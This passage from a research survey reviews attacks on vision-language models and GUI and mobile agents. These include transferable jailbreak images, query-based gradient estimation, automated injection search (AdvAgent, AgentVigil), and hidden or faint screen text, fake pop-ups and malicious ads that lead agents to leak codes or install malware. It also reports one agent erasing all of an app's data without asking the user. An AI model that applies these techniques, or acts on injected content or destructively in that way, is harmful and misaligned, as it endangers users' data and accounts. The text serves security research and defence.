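That exception points to the projector. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), a team that included Meta researchers, attacked Meta's Chameleon models, which have a different design that converts pictures into tokens and processes them together with text. Images computed with access to the model's weights produced harmful information for 72.5% of requests but, according to Gupta and colleagues, also failed to transfer between models.

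Gupta and colleagues, who include some of the researchers from the first study, then tested an explanation. They argue that text is the real input to a VLM's language model, while a picture acts more like a change to the model's internal numbers. Each VLM's projector converts images into numbers in its own way, so an image that pushes one language model towards a harmful answer has no predictable effect on another.

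Several of their results fit this account:

- They optimised strings of text on two VLMs at a time and tried them on 14 others. The strings succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the target, whereas images had hardly transferred to any model from the same collection.
- They compared how VLMs represented the same 100 pictures. No two VLMs had similar representations just after the projector, but those with the same language model had similar ones again by its last layer.
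- They skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the numbers that enter the language model. The resulting attacks did transfer.

The last result helps show where the obstacle is, but outside attackers could not use it because they can only supply a picture, which has to pass through the projector.

Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed another explanation, that images give the optimiser too much freedom. Their images had 786,432 pixel values, each with 256 possible settings, which allows about 10 to the power of 1.9 million images. The text strings in a well-known earlier attack allowed only about 10 to the power of 100. With so many options, the optimiser can find an image that jailbreaks eight models at once without exploiting anything they have in common with a ninth. Consistent with this, jailbreaking eight models took no more steps than jailbreaking one. Wu and colleagues' finding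 that a lower resolution improved transfer also supports this explanation. The two explanations are compatible, since restricting the search might avoid changes that depend on one model's projector.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and said that limited computing power had kept them from trying more sophisticated methods. *FORCE*, a 2026 conference paper that Nie and colleagues cite, has since proposed a way to make visual jailbreaks transfer.

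### Changing what the model sees and dictating what it does

These studies suggest that an attacker can more easily change what an unknown model recognises in a picture than make it produce a chosen command. Consistent with this, Seip and Hein's images, which drew attention to a product without making the model recognise it as something else, failed on both closed models.

A plausible mechanism is that every working VLM must pass the information "elephant" from its encoder to its language model in some form, even though projectors differ. If an image gives the encoder the features of an elephant, each model's own projector can pass them on. But unless a command appears as readable text in the picture, normal training doesn't teach different models to turn the same faint pattern into the same words.

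In Wu and colleagues' tests of agents, half of the false captions from GPT-4o led to the attacker's goal (38 out of 76), compared with about a third of those from the public model (62 out of 184). The GPT-4o captions came from an attack that aimed at plain descriptions, such as a different colour. Many of the public model's captions contained orders, which GPT-4o may have been less likely to follow. The same attack worked 67% of the time on the older GPT-4V, and the researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. However, the two fractions come from different sets of tasks, and the 76 tasks may have been easier.

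The rest of the evidence has a similar weakness, because the studies differ in how they define success as well as in the attacker's goal. A caption counts as a success if it is roughly about the right subject, so thousands of different sentences would qualify. Aichberger and colleagues accepted only one sequence of 33 tokens. The criterion alone can change a rate substantially. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 13% when every keyword had to match, and O-Attack's approaches zero on many models at the strictest thresholds.

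The methods also differ. M-Attack mostly failed without random cropping, which Schaeffer and colleagues' objective did not include. Some of the gap between the two kinds of attack may therefore reflect better optimisation. Gupta and colleagues' text strings were designed to force harmful answers, yet they often transferred, so attacks that force a particular answer are not always tied to one model. The difficulty arises when the attack uses an image.

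To test this explanation fairly, researchers would compute two images using the same surrogates, ε and augmentation, one to make a product look different and the other to produce a command that selects it. They would then give both images to the same closed agent and count how often each led it to buy the product. None of these studies made that comparison, so the explanation fits the results but remains untested.

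If an attack computed on a substitute model can only change what a closed agent perceives in an image, that limits what an attacker can achieve. A seller could make a black phone case look red to an agent whose user asked for a red one, and an attacker could mislead a moderation system in the same way. But it is hard to see how a false impression of a phone case would make the agent open a particular web address.

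The boundary between changing what a model sees and giving it instructions may not be firm. One of Wu and colleagues' target descriptions was of an image that appeared to contain a written word. An attacker who could make a model read a whole sentence that people cannot see could use it to give the model instructions. But a single word is far from a full instruction, and the study reports no separate success rate for that example.

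### Estimating the risk of transfer

A developer could try to estimate how exposed a closed model is before anyone attacks it by measuring how similar it is to public models. Gupta and colleagues tried this with language models, using attacks on their internal representations. The average cosine similarity of the representations was above 0.9 among 13 versions of the same Llama model, where the attacks transferred well, and below 0.05 between independently developed models, where the attacks mostly failed.

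CKA separated the two groups less well. It was above 0.99 for the related models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent ones, so a high score would have given a false alarm for some pairs. Cosine similarity can only compare models with the same number of internal dimensions. Gupta and colleagues describe both measures as heuristics that nobody has shown to be sufficient for predicting transfer. Nie and colleagues, who used CKA to design O-Attack, warn that a high CKA score does not guarantee success on an unseen model.

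Developers can instead try to estimate a range for the risk by using two kinds of attack. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) do this for AI systems that review scientific papers, where an attacker alters a figure in a submitted paper to get a better review. They compute some attacks with the reviewing model's own gradients, to get an upper bound on its vulnerability, and others on an open surrogate, to study transfer to other reviewing models. With full access, altered figures raised the total of eight scores, each out of ten, by up to 14.11 points, or nearly two points per score on average. This is the worst case for a known model, and an author who does not know which model will review the paper should expect a smaller gain.

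The lower end of such a bracket depends on the best transfer attack available at the time. A developer who had tested GPT-5.4 with M-Attack would have measured a 29.1% success rate, while O-Attack reached 77.2% with the same surrogates and ε.

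## Attacks built from the agent's replies

An attacker who can run the target agent may not need a surrogate, because the agent's replies show which changes work. The number of attempts needed depends on how much each reply reveals and on what the attacker changes.

### Measuring a gradient from outside

An attacker without the weights can measure a gradient by experiment, one pixel value at a time. Suppose the provider returns a score F(x) with every reply, such as the probability that the agent will pick the seller's phone case when the photo is x. The seller raises one pixel value by a small amount h and notes the score, then lowers the same value by h and notes the score again. The estimate for pixel value i is

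gradient_i ≈ ( F(x + h·e_i) − F(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

where e_i is 1 at that pixel value and 0 everywhere else.

Estimating a gradient takes two queries per pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, or about 35 days at ten seconds per query. PGD often needs hundreds of gradients. Running queries in parallel would save time but not money. A single gradient would cost about $720 at the 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand predictions.

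Decisions alone reveal far less than scores. Suppose a small change to the photo raises the probability of a pick from 20% to 20.4%. An exact score shows the rise after one query per version. A seller who sees only which case the agent picks would have to count picks over about 80,000 runs of each version before the difference reached two standard errors. If the agent always picked the most likely product, the count would not change. A change that raised the probability to 30% would show up after about 150 runs of each version. An attacker who sees only decisions therefore does much better with changes that have large effects.

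### Random patterns, squares and boundaries

Researchers who attacked image classifiers found several ways to use fewer queries. Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixels at once in random patterns, using a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). For each pattern u, they added a small amount of it to the image, then subtracted the same amount, and compared the two scores:

estimated gradient = (1 / 2nσ) × sum over n patterns of [ F(x + σu) − F(x − σu) ] · u

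σ sets the strength of the patterns. The gradient estimate moves towards patterns that raise the score and away from those that lower it. The attacker then uses the estimate in ordinary PGD. Ilyas and colleagues report that this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier attacks that estimated gradients.

The linear model from the discussion of PGD shows why a rough estimate can be enough. In that model, an attacker who knows the sign of every weight can shift the score by 9.4. NES used a median of 11,550 queries when the classifier returned full scores, which is 4% of the queries that a full measurement of the linear model takes. With that many queries, an attacker would get about 58% of the signs right, which would shift the score by about 1.5 and multiply the odds of the attacker's action by more than four.

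Attackers can also search for a coarser change. If the seller changes each block of 16 by 16 pixels as a unit, the photo has only 588 values to measure, which takes 1,176 queries, or a little over three hours at ten seconds each. But pixels in the same block may need to change in opposite directions, which this method doesn't allow.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image by about as much as ε allows and keeps the change if the score improves. In untargeted attacks on standard image classifiers, it needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of its kind. It also outperformed some white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. Random search does not use the model's gradients, so it is not misled by some defences that distort them without making the model robust.

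All of these methods are score-based. For a classifier that returned only labels, Ilyas and colleagues had to build a substitute for the score. They started from an image that already had the label they wanted and gradually moved it towards the original. At each stage, they added random noise to the image many times and counted how often the label stayed the same. The count indicated how robust the label was, but each count took many queries, which helps explain why the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 2.7 million.

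Nie and colleagues list HopSkipJump as another decision-based attack. It also starts from a picture with the desired label, moves it towards the original until the label is about to change, and tests small random changes there to find out which way the boundary between the two labels runs. To use such a method, the seller would first need a photo, however conspicuous, that already makes the agent buy the case.

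### Why agents are harder to query

Each query to an agent may require running a whole task, whereas a classifier only has to label one image. The task might include a search, several pages and a purchase that the attacker has to undo before the next attempt. If each run took 100 seconds, 11,550 runs would take 13 days and 2.7 million would take more than eight years. If the provider sells access to the model behind the agent, an attacker could save time by sending it a prepared screenshot directly, but would then have to guess the system prompt and how the agent's software processes the screenshot.

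Agents also vary from run to run, so the attacker must repeat each test to tell a real improvement from chance. The attacker usually sees only the agent's actions, though the position of a click can show whether an altered screen moved it slightly off target or not at all.

Providers can limit the number of queries or close an account that behaves suspiciously. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes detecting attacks from the sequence of queries, since methods such as NES send long runs of nearly identical images. Attackers can respond by spreading their queries further apart or disguising each image with a transformation, and the researchers tested the defence against both tactics. Detection is harder for GUI agents because an honest user's agent also sends many nearly identical screenshots.

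No one appears to have published a pixel-level query attack on a closed agent. Aichberger and colleagues had the target's weights, as did Ran and Zhao, and Nie and colleagues computed their images without querying the closed models. The nearest precedent is a 2018 targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues on Google Cloud Vision, a closed image classifier. The cost of querying agents may explain the gap, but nobody has shown that such an attack would fail.

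An attack that combines surrogates with queries could need far fewer runs. The seller could compute 20 altered photos on surrogates, try each one on the real agent and upload the best. That would take a few hundred runs even with repeated tests, and the seller would need to see only the agent's decisions. Researchers have studied this combination against classifiers, but its success rate against a closed agent is unknown.

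### Searching for a distracting icon

Most researchers who build attacks from an agent's replies search over text or interface elements instead of pixels. A language model can propose a few candidates that are likely to have a large effect, so the search needs far fewer queries than one over pixels.

*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* describes an attack that adds ordinary, harmless icons to a screenshot so that the model clicks in the wrong place. A VLM called the editor receives the screenshot, the instruction and the position of the correct button, then describes up to three icons and where each should go. The software finds the closest matches in a large collection of real icons, rejects any that cover the correct button or look too much like it, and pastes the rest onto the screenshot. The model under attack then chooses where to click.

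The search tries three proposals per round for up to five rounds, so it makes at most 15 queries per screen. It stops when the model misses the correct button. Otherwise it keeps the proposal that moved the click furthest from the button's centre and adds more icons to that version in the next round. The click position therefore partly substitutes for the probability that a score-based attack would use to compare proposals.

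The researchers tested 19 models on 885 phone, web and desktop screens. They ran the search against an open-weight model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and then showed the resulting screens to the others. For comparison, they pasted randomly chosen icons in random places. These are the shares of screens on which each model missed the correct button, counting only those it had got right without added icons:

| Model | Random icons | Icons found by the search |
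|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.5% | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 33.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4% | 51.7% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 29.3% | 56.5% |

Claude clicked on one of the added icons in 15.3% of cases, while the models almost never clicked on random icons. The other misses were clicks elsewhere on the screen.

These rates are cumulative, so a screen counts as a success if any of its versions (up to 15) misled the model. After the first round of three versions, the rate for Claude was only 7.0%. An attacker who publishes one version and cannot test it on the victim's screen should expect a lower rate than the table shows.

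The icons transferred so well between models that the target's own replies seem to have mattered little. Icons found by searching against GUI-Owl-7B misled UI-TARS on 34.4% of screens, slightly more than the 33.0% for icons found using UI-TARS's own replies. On Claude, the two sets succeeded on 21.9% and 22.2% of screens. The researchers conclude that the icons exploit ambiguities that many models share. The same editor made both sets from the same instructions, so much of the attack's strength may come from the editor's knowledge of interfaces. Using a stronger editor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised the success rate on UI-TARS from 33.0% to 42.4%.

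The researchers also adapted Square Attack to this setting by moving icons around the screen instead of changing pixels, and judged each attempt by where the model clicked. With the same number of queries as the full method, this version made UI-TARS miss on 18.0% of screens. The model clicked on an added icon on 8.4% of screens, compared with 23.7% for the full method.

The attack assumes more control than most outsiders have. The attacker can place icons almost anywhere on the screenshot, including in another company's toolbar, and knows the instruction and the right answer. The tests covered only single clicks, so they do not measure how often an agent would notice the mistake and recover.

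### Learning from successes and failures

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to write attacks on web agents. The attacker controls a page's code, for example as a developer of the site or through a software library that the site uses, and adds text that the browser does not display but the agent still reads. The goal is to change one detail of the user's request, such as which company's shares the agent buys.

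GPT-4 first wrote ten candidate texts for each of 240 training tasks, which implies about 2,400 attempts on the agent. The researchers recorded only whether each attempt succeeded. They then trained a small open-weight model, first to imitate the successful texts and then on pairs of successful and failed texts. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the successful text in each pair more probable relative to the failed one. Pairs were useful because a one-word difference could determine whether the agent obeyed.

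On 200 new tasks, the trained model's texts succeeded 97.5% of the time against the SeeAct agent running on GPT-4V. A version of the model trained for the agent running on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 99.8% of the time there. An attempt succeeded if the agent's next action exactly matched the attacker's. The second training stage, which used failed attempts, raised the rate on GPT-4V from 69.5% to 97.5%. Text optimised with gradients on an open-weight VLM never succeeded against either agent.

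The model learned attacks specific to the agent it had queried. Xu and colleagues took 100 texts that had worked on GPT-4V and tried them on Gemini, where only 18% succeeded. Moving the text elsewhere on the page reduced the success rate on GPT-4V to 71%, and to 26% on finance sites. Both models are now old, and the attack needs control of the page's code, so the high rates are weak evidence of what a reviewer or seller could do to a current agent.

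*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu et al., 2025) assumes a weaker attacker, who can change only content such as a product listing or a calendar entry. Its method is based on fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs. Starting from known attack texts, a language model creates new versions by shortening, expanding, rephrasing or combining them, and the agent then processes these in a range of tasks. The attacker learns only whether each attack succeeded.

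Success or failure on one task says little, so AgentVigil scores each text by its success rate across tasks and adds a bonus if it works on a task where every earlier text failed. It chooses the next text to alter with a rule called UCB1, which in simplified form gives each text a priority of

average score + c · √( ln N / n )

where n is how often the search has chosen that text, N is the total number of choices and c is a constant. The second term is large for texts that the search has rarely tried. With c at 1, a text that has averaged 0.4 over two trials gets a priority of 1.6 after 22 trials in total, while one that has averaged 0.5 over the other 20 gets 0.9. The search therefore tries the less familiar text next.

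In AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle email, calendars and similar tools, the search produced 30 new texts. Its success rate against an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini was 71%, compared with 38% for the environment's own hand-written attacks. In VisualWebArena, it produced 100 new texts and reached 70% against GPT-4o, compared with 36%. The search required many more runs than texts, because each text needed runs on many tasks. If the researchers tested all 100 texts on all 99 tasks in the VisualWebArena search, they needed 9,900 runs.

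Much of the improvement came from the starting collection, which alone succeeded 63% of the time in AgentDojo and 54% in VisualWebArena. The search added 8 and 16 percentage points, respectively.

The researchers then tried the five best texts on new tasks and other models, counting an attack as successful if any of the five worked:

| Test environment | Model | Hand-written attacks | AgentVigil |
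|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini (used in the search) | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o (used in the search) | 44% | 59% |
| VisualWebArena | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 67% |
| VisualWebArena | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The texts did worse than the hand-written attacks on Claude in both environments. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler wording. An attacker who can query the agent the victim uses therefore has an advantage over one who has to guess which it is. The same was true of AdvAgent, but not of the injected icons.

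Later methods use more detailed feedback. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes a search guided by the sequence of tools that the agent calls, so even a failed attempt can be informative. The search suits developers who test their own agents. An outsider can use it only if the product shows its tool calls.

### Gradients, learning, search and people

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers against 12 published defences for language models. Some defences were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, and others to stop agents from obeying instructions hidden in data. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

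The search resembled AgentVigil, with a language model proposing new texts after seeing earlier attempts and the agent's responses. The researchers found that success or failure alone gave the search no way to measure progress, so it was almost guessing. They therefore had a second language model read the agent's output and rate each failed attempt from 1 to 10. The attacker can get this score from the agent's visible behaviour, without the provider supplying one.

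On AgentDojo tasks with no added defence, the search often succeeded within a few dozen queries:

| Model | Fixed attack text | Search | Median queries when the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, trained to resist such attacks | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The limit was 800 queries per task, but the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. These counts are not directly comparable with the 11,550 queries for NES, because NES had to keep its changes nearly invisible, while these attacks used plain-language text. They do show that an attacker willing to use readable text can afford to query a commercial model.

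People did even better in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the researchers also gave to the search, which succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario while the search had a single run. Among the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person was therefore only slightly ahead of the search, and most of the advantage came from having many people try.

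The study provides less evidence about gradients, because Nasr and colleagues used a gradient method against only one defence. It succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They still recommend the other methods for text, because a gradient describes small continuous changes, while an attacker has to replace whole words, which can affect the model unpredictably. Pixels can be changed by small amounts, and the researchers note that simple gradient algorithms break the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than people can. The ranking of attackers therefore applies to written attacks, and nobody has run the same contest with altered images on an agent's screen.

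The contest also shows that a low success rate per attempt can be misleading. In one challenge, only 0.2% of submitted texts worked on GPT-5 Mini. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of working, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

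## Black-box attacks on mobile agents

In 2025, Yang and colleagues described black-box attack algorithms for mobile agents as unexplored. Researchers have since tested mobile agents in thousands of scenarios without using the models' weights, almost always with readable text or fake interface elements. Attacks that alter pixels have received far less attention, and no published study appears to have tried a non-semantic image attack on a mobile agent that runs on a closed model.

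### How phones differ from browsers

Android runs every app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading or changing another app's code and data. AdvAgent's attacker could add hidden text to a web page's source code, but an outsider cannot do that to a phone app. *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders mostly cannot use the pop-ups and invisible elements from many web studies on a phone, because the operating system controls the permissions these attacks require.

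Strangers can still get content onto the screen through listings and posts, and a notification can show the agent a stranger's message during an unrelated task. Many apps also display advertisements and embedded web pages that their developers did not write.

A malicious app on the phone can do more. If the user grants permission, it can draw over other apps or use Android's accessibility services to monitor them and read text as the user types. Android provides these services for tools such as screen readers. *MobileProbe* (2026) points out that a modified copy of a genuine app can show anything in its own window without extra permissions. Agents that control the phone from a computer add another weakness, because the user has to leave on a debugging connection meant for developers.

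One photo or advertisement can also fill much of a phone's small screen, which may help transferred attacks, as Wu and colleagues suggested. But the user may be holding the phone and watching, so an attack has to finish before they react, look like ordinary content or stay out of sight.

### What the attackers need

Success rates from the main studies are hard to compare without knowing what each attacker needs, because posting a comment requires only an account, while a malicious app must first get onto the phone. In AgentHazard, a test system built by Liu, Ye and colleagues, the attacker can only publish content in existing apps, and *MIRAGE* makes a similar assumption. *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied advertisements and messages, and *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) used pop-up windows and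 fake notifications. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumed that the victim had installed a malicious app.

| Study | What the attacker needs | What the agent encounters | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | A normal way to publish content in an app | False text in posts, listings, messages or file names | Live tasks and single screens |
| *MIRAGE* | An account | False text in reviews, comments and profiles | Single screenshots |
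| Du and colleagues | An advertisement, message or email that reaches the phone | Instructions, often followed by links to other pages | Live tasks |
| *GhostEI-Bench* | In most cases, a way to draw over other apps | Pop-up windows and fake text messages | Live tasks on simulated phones |
| Zhang, Xie and colleagues | A malicious app, usually with extra permissions | Hidden text, fake login pages and altered screenshots | Two physical phones |

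None of the five studies tested a model released in 2026, so their success rates describe models from 2025 or earlier.

### Posts and reviews

AgentHazard runs as an app on the test phone. When the agent reaches a chosen screen, the app draws false text over an existing title or message and changes the matching entry in the view hierarchy, so the agent gets the same text from the screen and the hierarchy. The app needs special access to do this, but it only imitates content that a stranger could have published. The false text averaged ten tokens and was meant to make the agent either tap a particular place or give up.

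Liu, Ye and colleagues tested six agents on 122 tasks in 12 apps, with several language models. An agent counted as misled if it took the attacker's action at any point, even if it later recovered and finished the task. These are some of the results:

| Agent and model | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A with GPT-4o | 47.4% | 18.9% | 50.5% |
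| M3A with GPT-4o-mini | 21.1% | 4.1% | 59.0% |
| UGround with GPT-4o | 46.7% | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| T3A with DeepSeek-R1, which receives no images | 44.1% | 30.3% | 41.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 55.3% | 52.4% | 8.8% |

The researchers report that their attacks misled agents 42.0% of the time on average, but most of the combinations in that average used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. They also ran more than 3,000 attacks on single screens from commercial apps such as YouTube and Spotify. Averaged over different ways of presenting the screen, these attacks misled GPT-4o 53.9% of the time, but the newer models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 only 17.5% and 13.7% of the time.

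Liu, Ye and colleagues conclude that visual input makes agents more vulnerable. GPT-5's misleading rate rose from 11.5% with the view hierarchy alone to 16.6% with the screenshot alone and 24.5% with both. Claude Sonnet 4 fits this pattern less well. Its rate was 18.6% with the screenshot alone but 11.3% with both, almost the same as with the view hierarchy alone.

The models were also vulnerable to different kinds of false text. GPT-4o gave up 67.8% of the time when the text encouraged it to stop, but tapped the attacker's target only 37.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up only 6.0% of the time but tapped the target 22.8% of the time. An attacker who does not know the model could use both kinds of text. In a test of 18 tasks with M3A and GPT-4o, a mixture misled the agent 83.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a single text aimed at a tap. Part of that increase may be because the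 mixture could succeed in two ways.

The researchers suggest, based on the low rate for UI-TARS-1.5, that training a model specifically for interfaces makes it more robust, but their own training experiment points the other way. Fine-tuning an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on ordinary interface tasks made it better at following on-screen cues, including an attacker's. Its success rate without an attack rose from 11.0% to 44.6%, but its misleading rate also rose, from 61.5% to 74.6%.

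Adding attacked screens, labelled with the correct actions, to the training data worked better. The misleading rate fell to 30.6%, while the success rate without an attack stayed at 43.0%. The test screens were unusually hard because larger models had got most of them wrong. But the training used the same kind of attack as the test, so a new kind might succeed more often.

A false message can do more damage than the attacker planned. In one run, a user asked an agent using GPT-4o to delete certain recipes from an app, and false text suggested the task was impossible. The agent concluded that the app was broken, opened the phone's settings and erased all the app's data without asking the user. Liu, Ye and colleagues chose this as an extreme case and recommend that agents get the user's consent before any destructive action.

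*MIRAGE* automates the writing of such attacks. One model finds places on a screenshot where users can post, another writes text suited to the app and the attacker's goal, and an image editor inserts it in the app's own style. From 96 screenshots of ten popular apps, the software produced 1,111 attacks with 11 different goals. The researchers showed each one to five models and counted a success if the model's next action was the one the attacker wanted:

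| Model | ASR |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.0% |

The attacker's goal affected the success rate much more than the choice of model did. Text that encouraged the agent to wait, scroll, answer or open a link worked up to 88% of the time. Attempts to make it tap the wrong item, follow an account, enable a permission or end the task worked 17% to 26% of the time. An average over all 11 goals is therefore a poor estimate of the risk of any particular harm.

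The rates are harder to interpret because the study has no matching test on clean screenshots. It used software-generated user requests designed to make a piece of user content a plausible but wrong target, so the models would probably have made some of the same mistakes without an attack. The only closed model tested was GPT-4o-mini.

Attacks that looked more realistic were no more successful. Human raters gave *MIRAGE*'s screenshots an average of 3.02 out of 5 for realism, compared with 2.52 for AgentHazard's. But on the three apps both covered, AgentHazard's texts succeeded 5 to 21 percentage points more often. Within *MIRAGE*, the correlation between realism and success was close to zero (−0.03).

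This weakens any defence that looks for badly made screens. The researchers asked an open-weight model to judge whether each screenshot was authentic. It caught 58.7% of the attacks but also rejected 36.5% of the clean screenshots. If errors on different screens were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten clean screens would be about 99%.

### Advertisements and messages

An advertiser or message sender can reach an agent without posting anything in the app where the user's task begins. Du and colleagues tested eight research agents, including Mobile-Agent-E, AppAgent and M3A, with models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. They designed eight attacks and repeated each case ten times, for about 2,000 trials. They recorded separately whether the agent received the malicious content, planned to act on it and completed the whole attack. They also ran the same tasks without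 attacks, because an agent too weak to finish the task can look safe.

The simplest attack was an advertisement that told the agent to tap it. The success rate is given as over 80% in the paper's summary, but as more than 60% for most agents and above 90% for full-screen in-app advertisements in the introduction. The attack needs no technical skill, but an attacker would have to get an advertising network to accept the advertisement. The researchers placed theirs in a modified notes app, so the success rates don't account for any screening by a network.

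A small banner has little room for instructions, but it can send the agent to a web page with longer ones. Du and colleagues used this method to make Mobile-Agent-E stop writing a note, look up details of the phone's network connection and email them to the attacker. In another attack, a WhatsApp message got the agent to open the phone's text messages, copy a one-time security code for a payment service and send it back.

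The agents also clicked through warnings meant for people. An advertisement in the notes app sent AppAgent to a page offering a fake app. Android warned that the file might be harmful, but the agent downloaded it anyway and continued with the installation. Mobile-Agent-E completed the malware attack more than 90% of the time. Weaker agents often stalled partway through long attacks, so a more capable agent can be more dangerous unless it is also more cautious.

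Such an installation would give an advertiser some of the access that Zhang, Xie and colleagues assume the attacker has from the start. Many of their attacks would still need permissions, but the agent might grant those too. In a related test, AppAgent installed an app from Google Play and gave it access to the user's calendar and notifications.

### Pop-ups and fake notifications

*GhostEI-Bench* tests how agents respond to unexpected pop-up windows and fake text messages during a task. A helper app on a simulated phone displays them when the agent reaches a certain point, such as just before it enters sensitive data. A real attacker could send a text message without installing anything, but would have much less control over when it arrived.

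Chen and colleagues wrote 110 cases across 14 apps. Pop-ups or fake messages were used in 75, 11 tested whether the agent mishandled private data already on the phone, and 24 contained harmful requests from the user. The overall results therefore cover more than attacks by outsiders, although the pop-ups and fake messages were the most effective of the three types.

A language model judged each run. The benchmark's vulnerability rate leaves out cases in which the agent failed without being deceived:

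vulnerability rate = (full successes + partial successes) / (all cases − the agent's own failures)

Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded fully or partly in 12 of the 110 cases (10.9%), and the agent failed on its own in 37. Excluding those 37 cases, its vulnerability rate is 12/73, or 16.4%. The other models' vulnerability rates ranged from 40.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 56.3% (an early version of UI-TARS).

Having the agent review its own work lowered the rate from 54.9% to 48.8% for GPT-4o and from 41.7% to 34.6% for the chat version of GPT-5. Step-by-step reasoning did not lower the rate, which rose from 55.1% to 60.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and stayed at 40.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate stayed the same only because of how the benchmark calculates it. Successful attacks on Gemini fell from 36 to 30, while its own failures rose from 20 to 35.

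Some of the models also appeared in AgentHazard's tests:

| Model | Misled by AgentHazard's false content | *GhostEI-Bench* vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5 | 17.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.7% | 50.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 8.8% | 47.0% |

The close match for GPT-4o and GPT-5 is partly a coincidence, since the two studies count different things, but both found GPT-5 far more robust than GPT-4o. Claude and UI-TARS resisted false posts well in AgentHazard but did badly in *GhostEI-Bench*, so an agent that ignores a deceptive comment may not ignore a pop-up. The difference may also arise because Claude had trouble locating items on the screen in *GhostEI-Bench*, and because *GhostEI-Bench* used the 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS, while AgentHazard used the commercial agent.

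### Text that people cannot see

All the attacks described so far put something on the screen that a watching user might notice. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found ways to hide readable content from the user without using gradients.

Some black-box attacks on mobile agents use the difference between a screenshot and the physical display. A screenshot includes pixels behind the camera opening and outside the display's rounded corners, where the user sees nothing. It also records text so faint that people would normally miss it. Most current mobile agents rely mainly on screenshots, according to *PriMobiBench* (2026), so they receive both the hidden pixels and the faint text.

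The researchers wrote a malicious app and tested it against five open-source agents, usually 20 times per attack. Each agent ran on a computer and controlled the phone through the debugging link. These are five of their seven attacks:

| What the malicious app does | Permission it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lays nearly transparent text over the screen | To draw over other apps | Six models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials |
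| Puts text in areas hidden by the corners or camera | To draw over other apps | All five agents read it |
| Shows a fake login page when the real app opens | Accessibility service | All five agents entered the user's details in all 20 trials |
| Changes the saved screenshot before the agent collects it | Access to shared storage | It worked in 19 or 20 of 20 trials on four agents, and the fifth saves no file |
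| Listens to text as the agent enters it | None | It worked in all 20 trials on three agents |

The nearly transparent text is most relevant to gradient attacks. The researchers treat 5% opacity as roughly the limit of what people can normally detect. Text at that opacity changes each pixel value by at most 5% of its range, or about 13/255, which is within the usual ε of 16/255. A perturbation budget therefore can't be used to distinguish very faint text from a computed pattern.

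A hidden sentence is much easier to make, because VLMs have already learned to read text. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro read the hidden text in every trial, even at the faintest setting, although the attacker had no access to their weights, no surrogate model and no earlier replies from them. An attacker can therefore use faint text to make a closed model read specific words without relying on transfer.

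But the models only had to read a harmless sentence, so in Du and colleagues' terms, the near-perfect rates measure whether an agent receives hidden content, not whether it would act on a hidden instruction. GPT-5 resisted most of the visible instructions in AgentHazard, and it might resist faint ones too.

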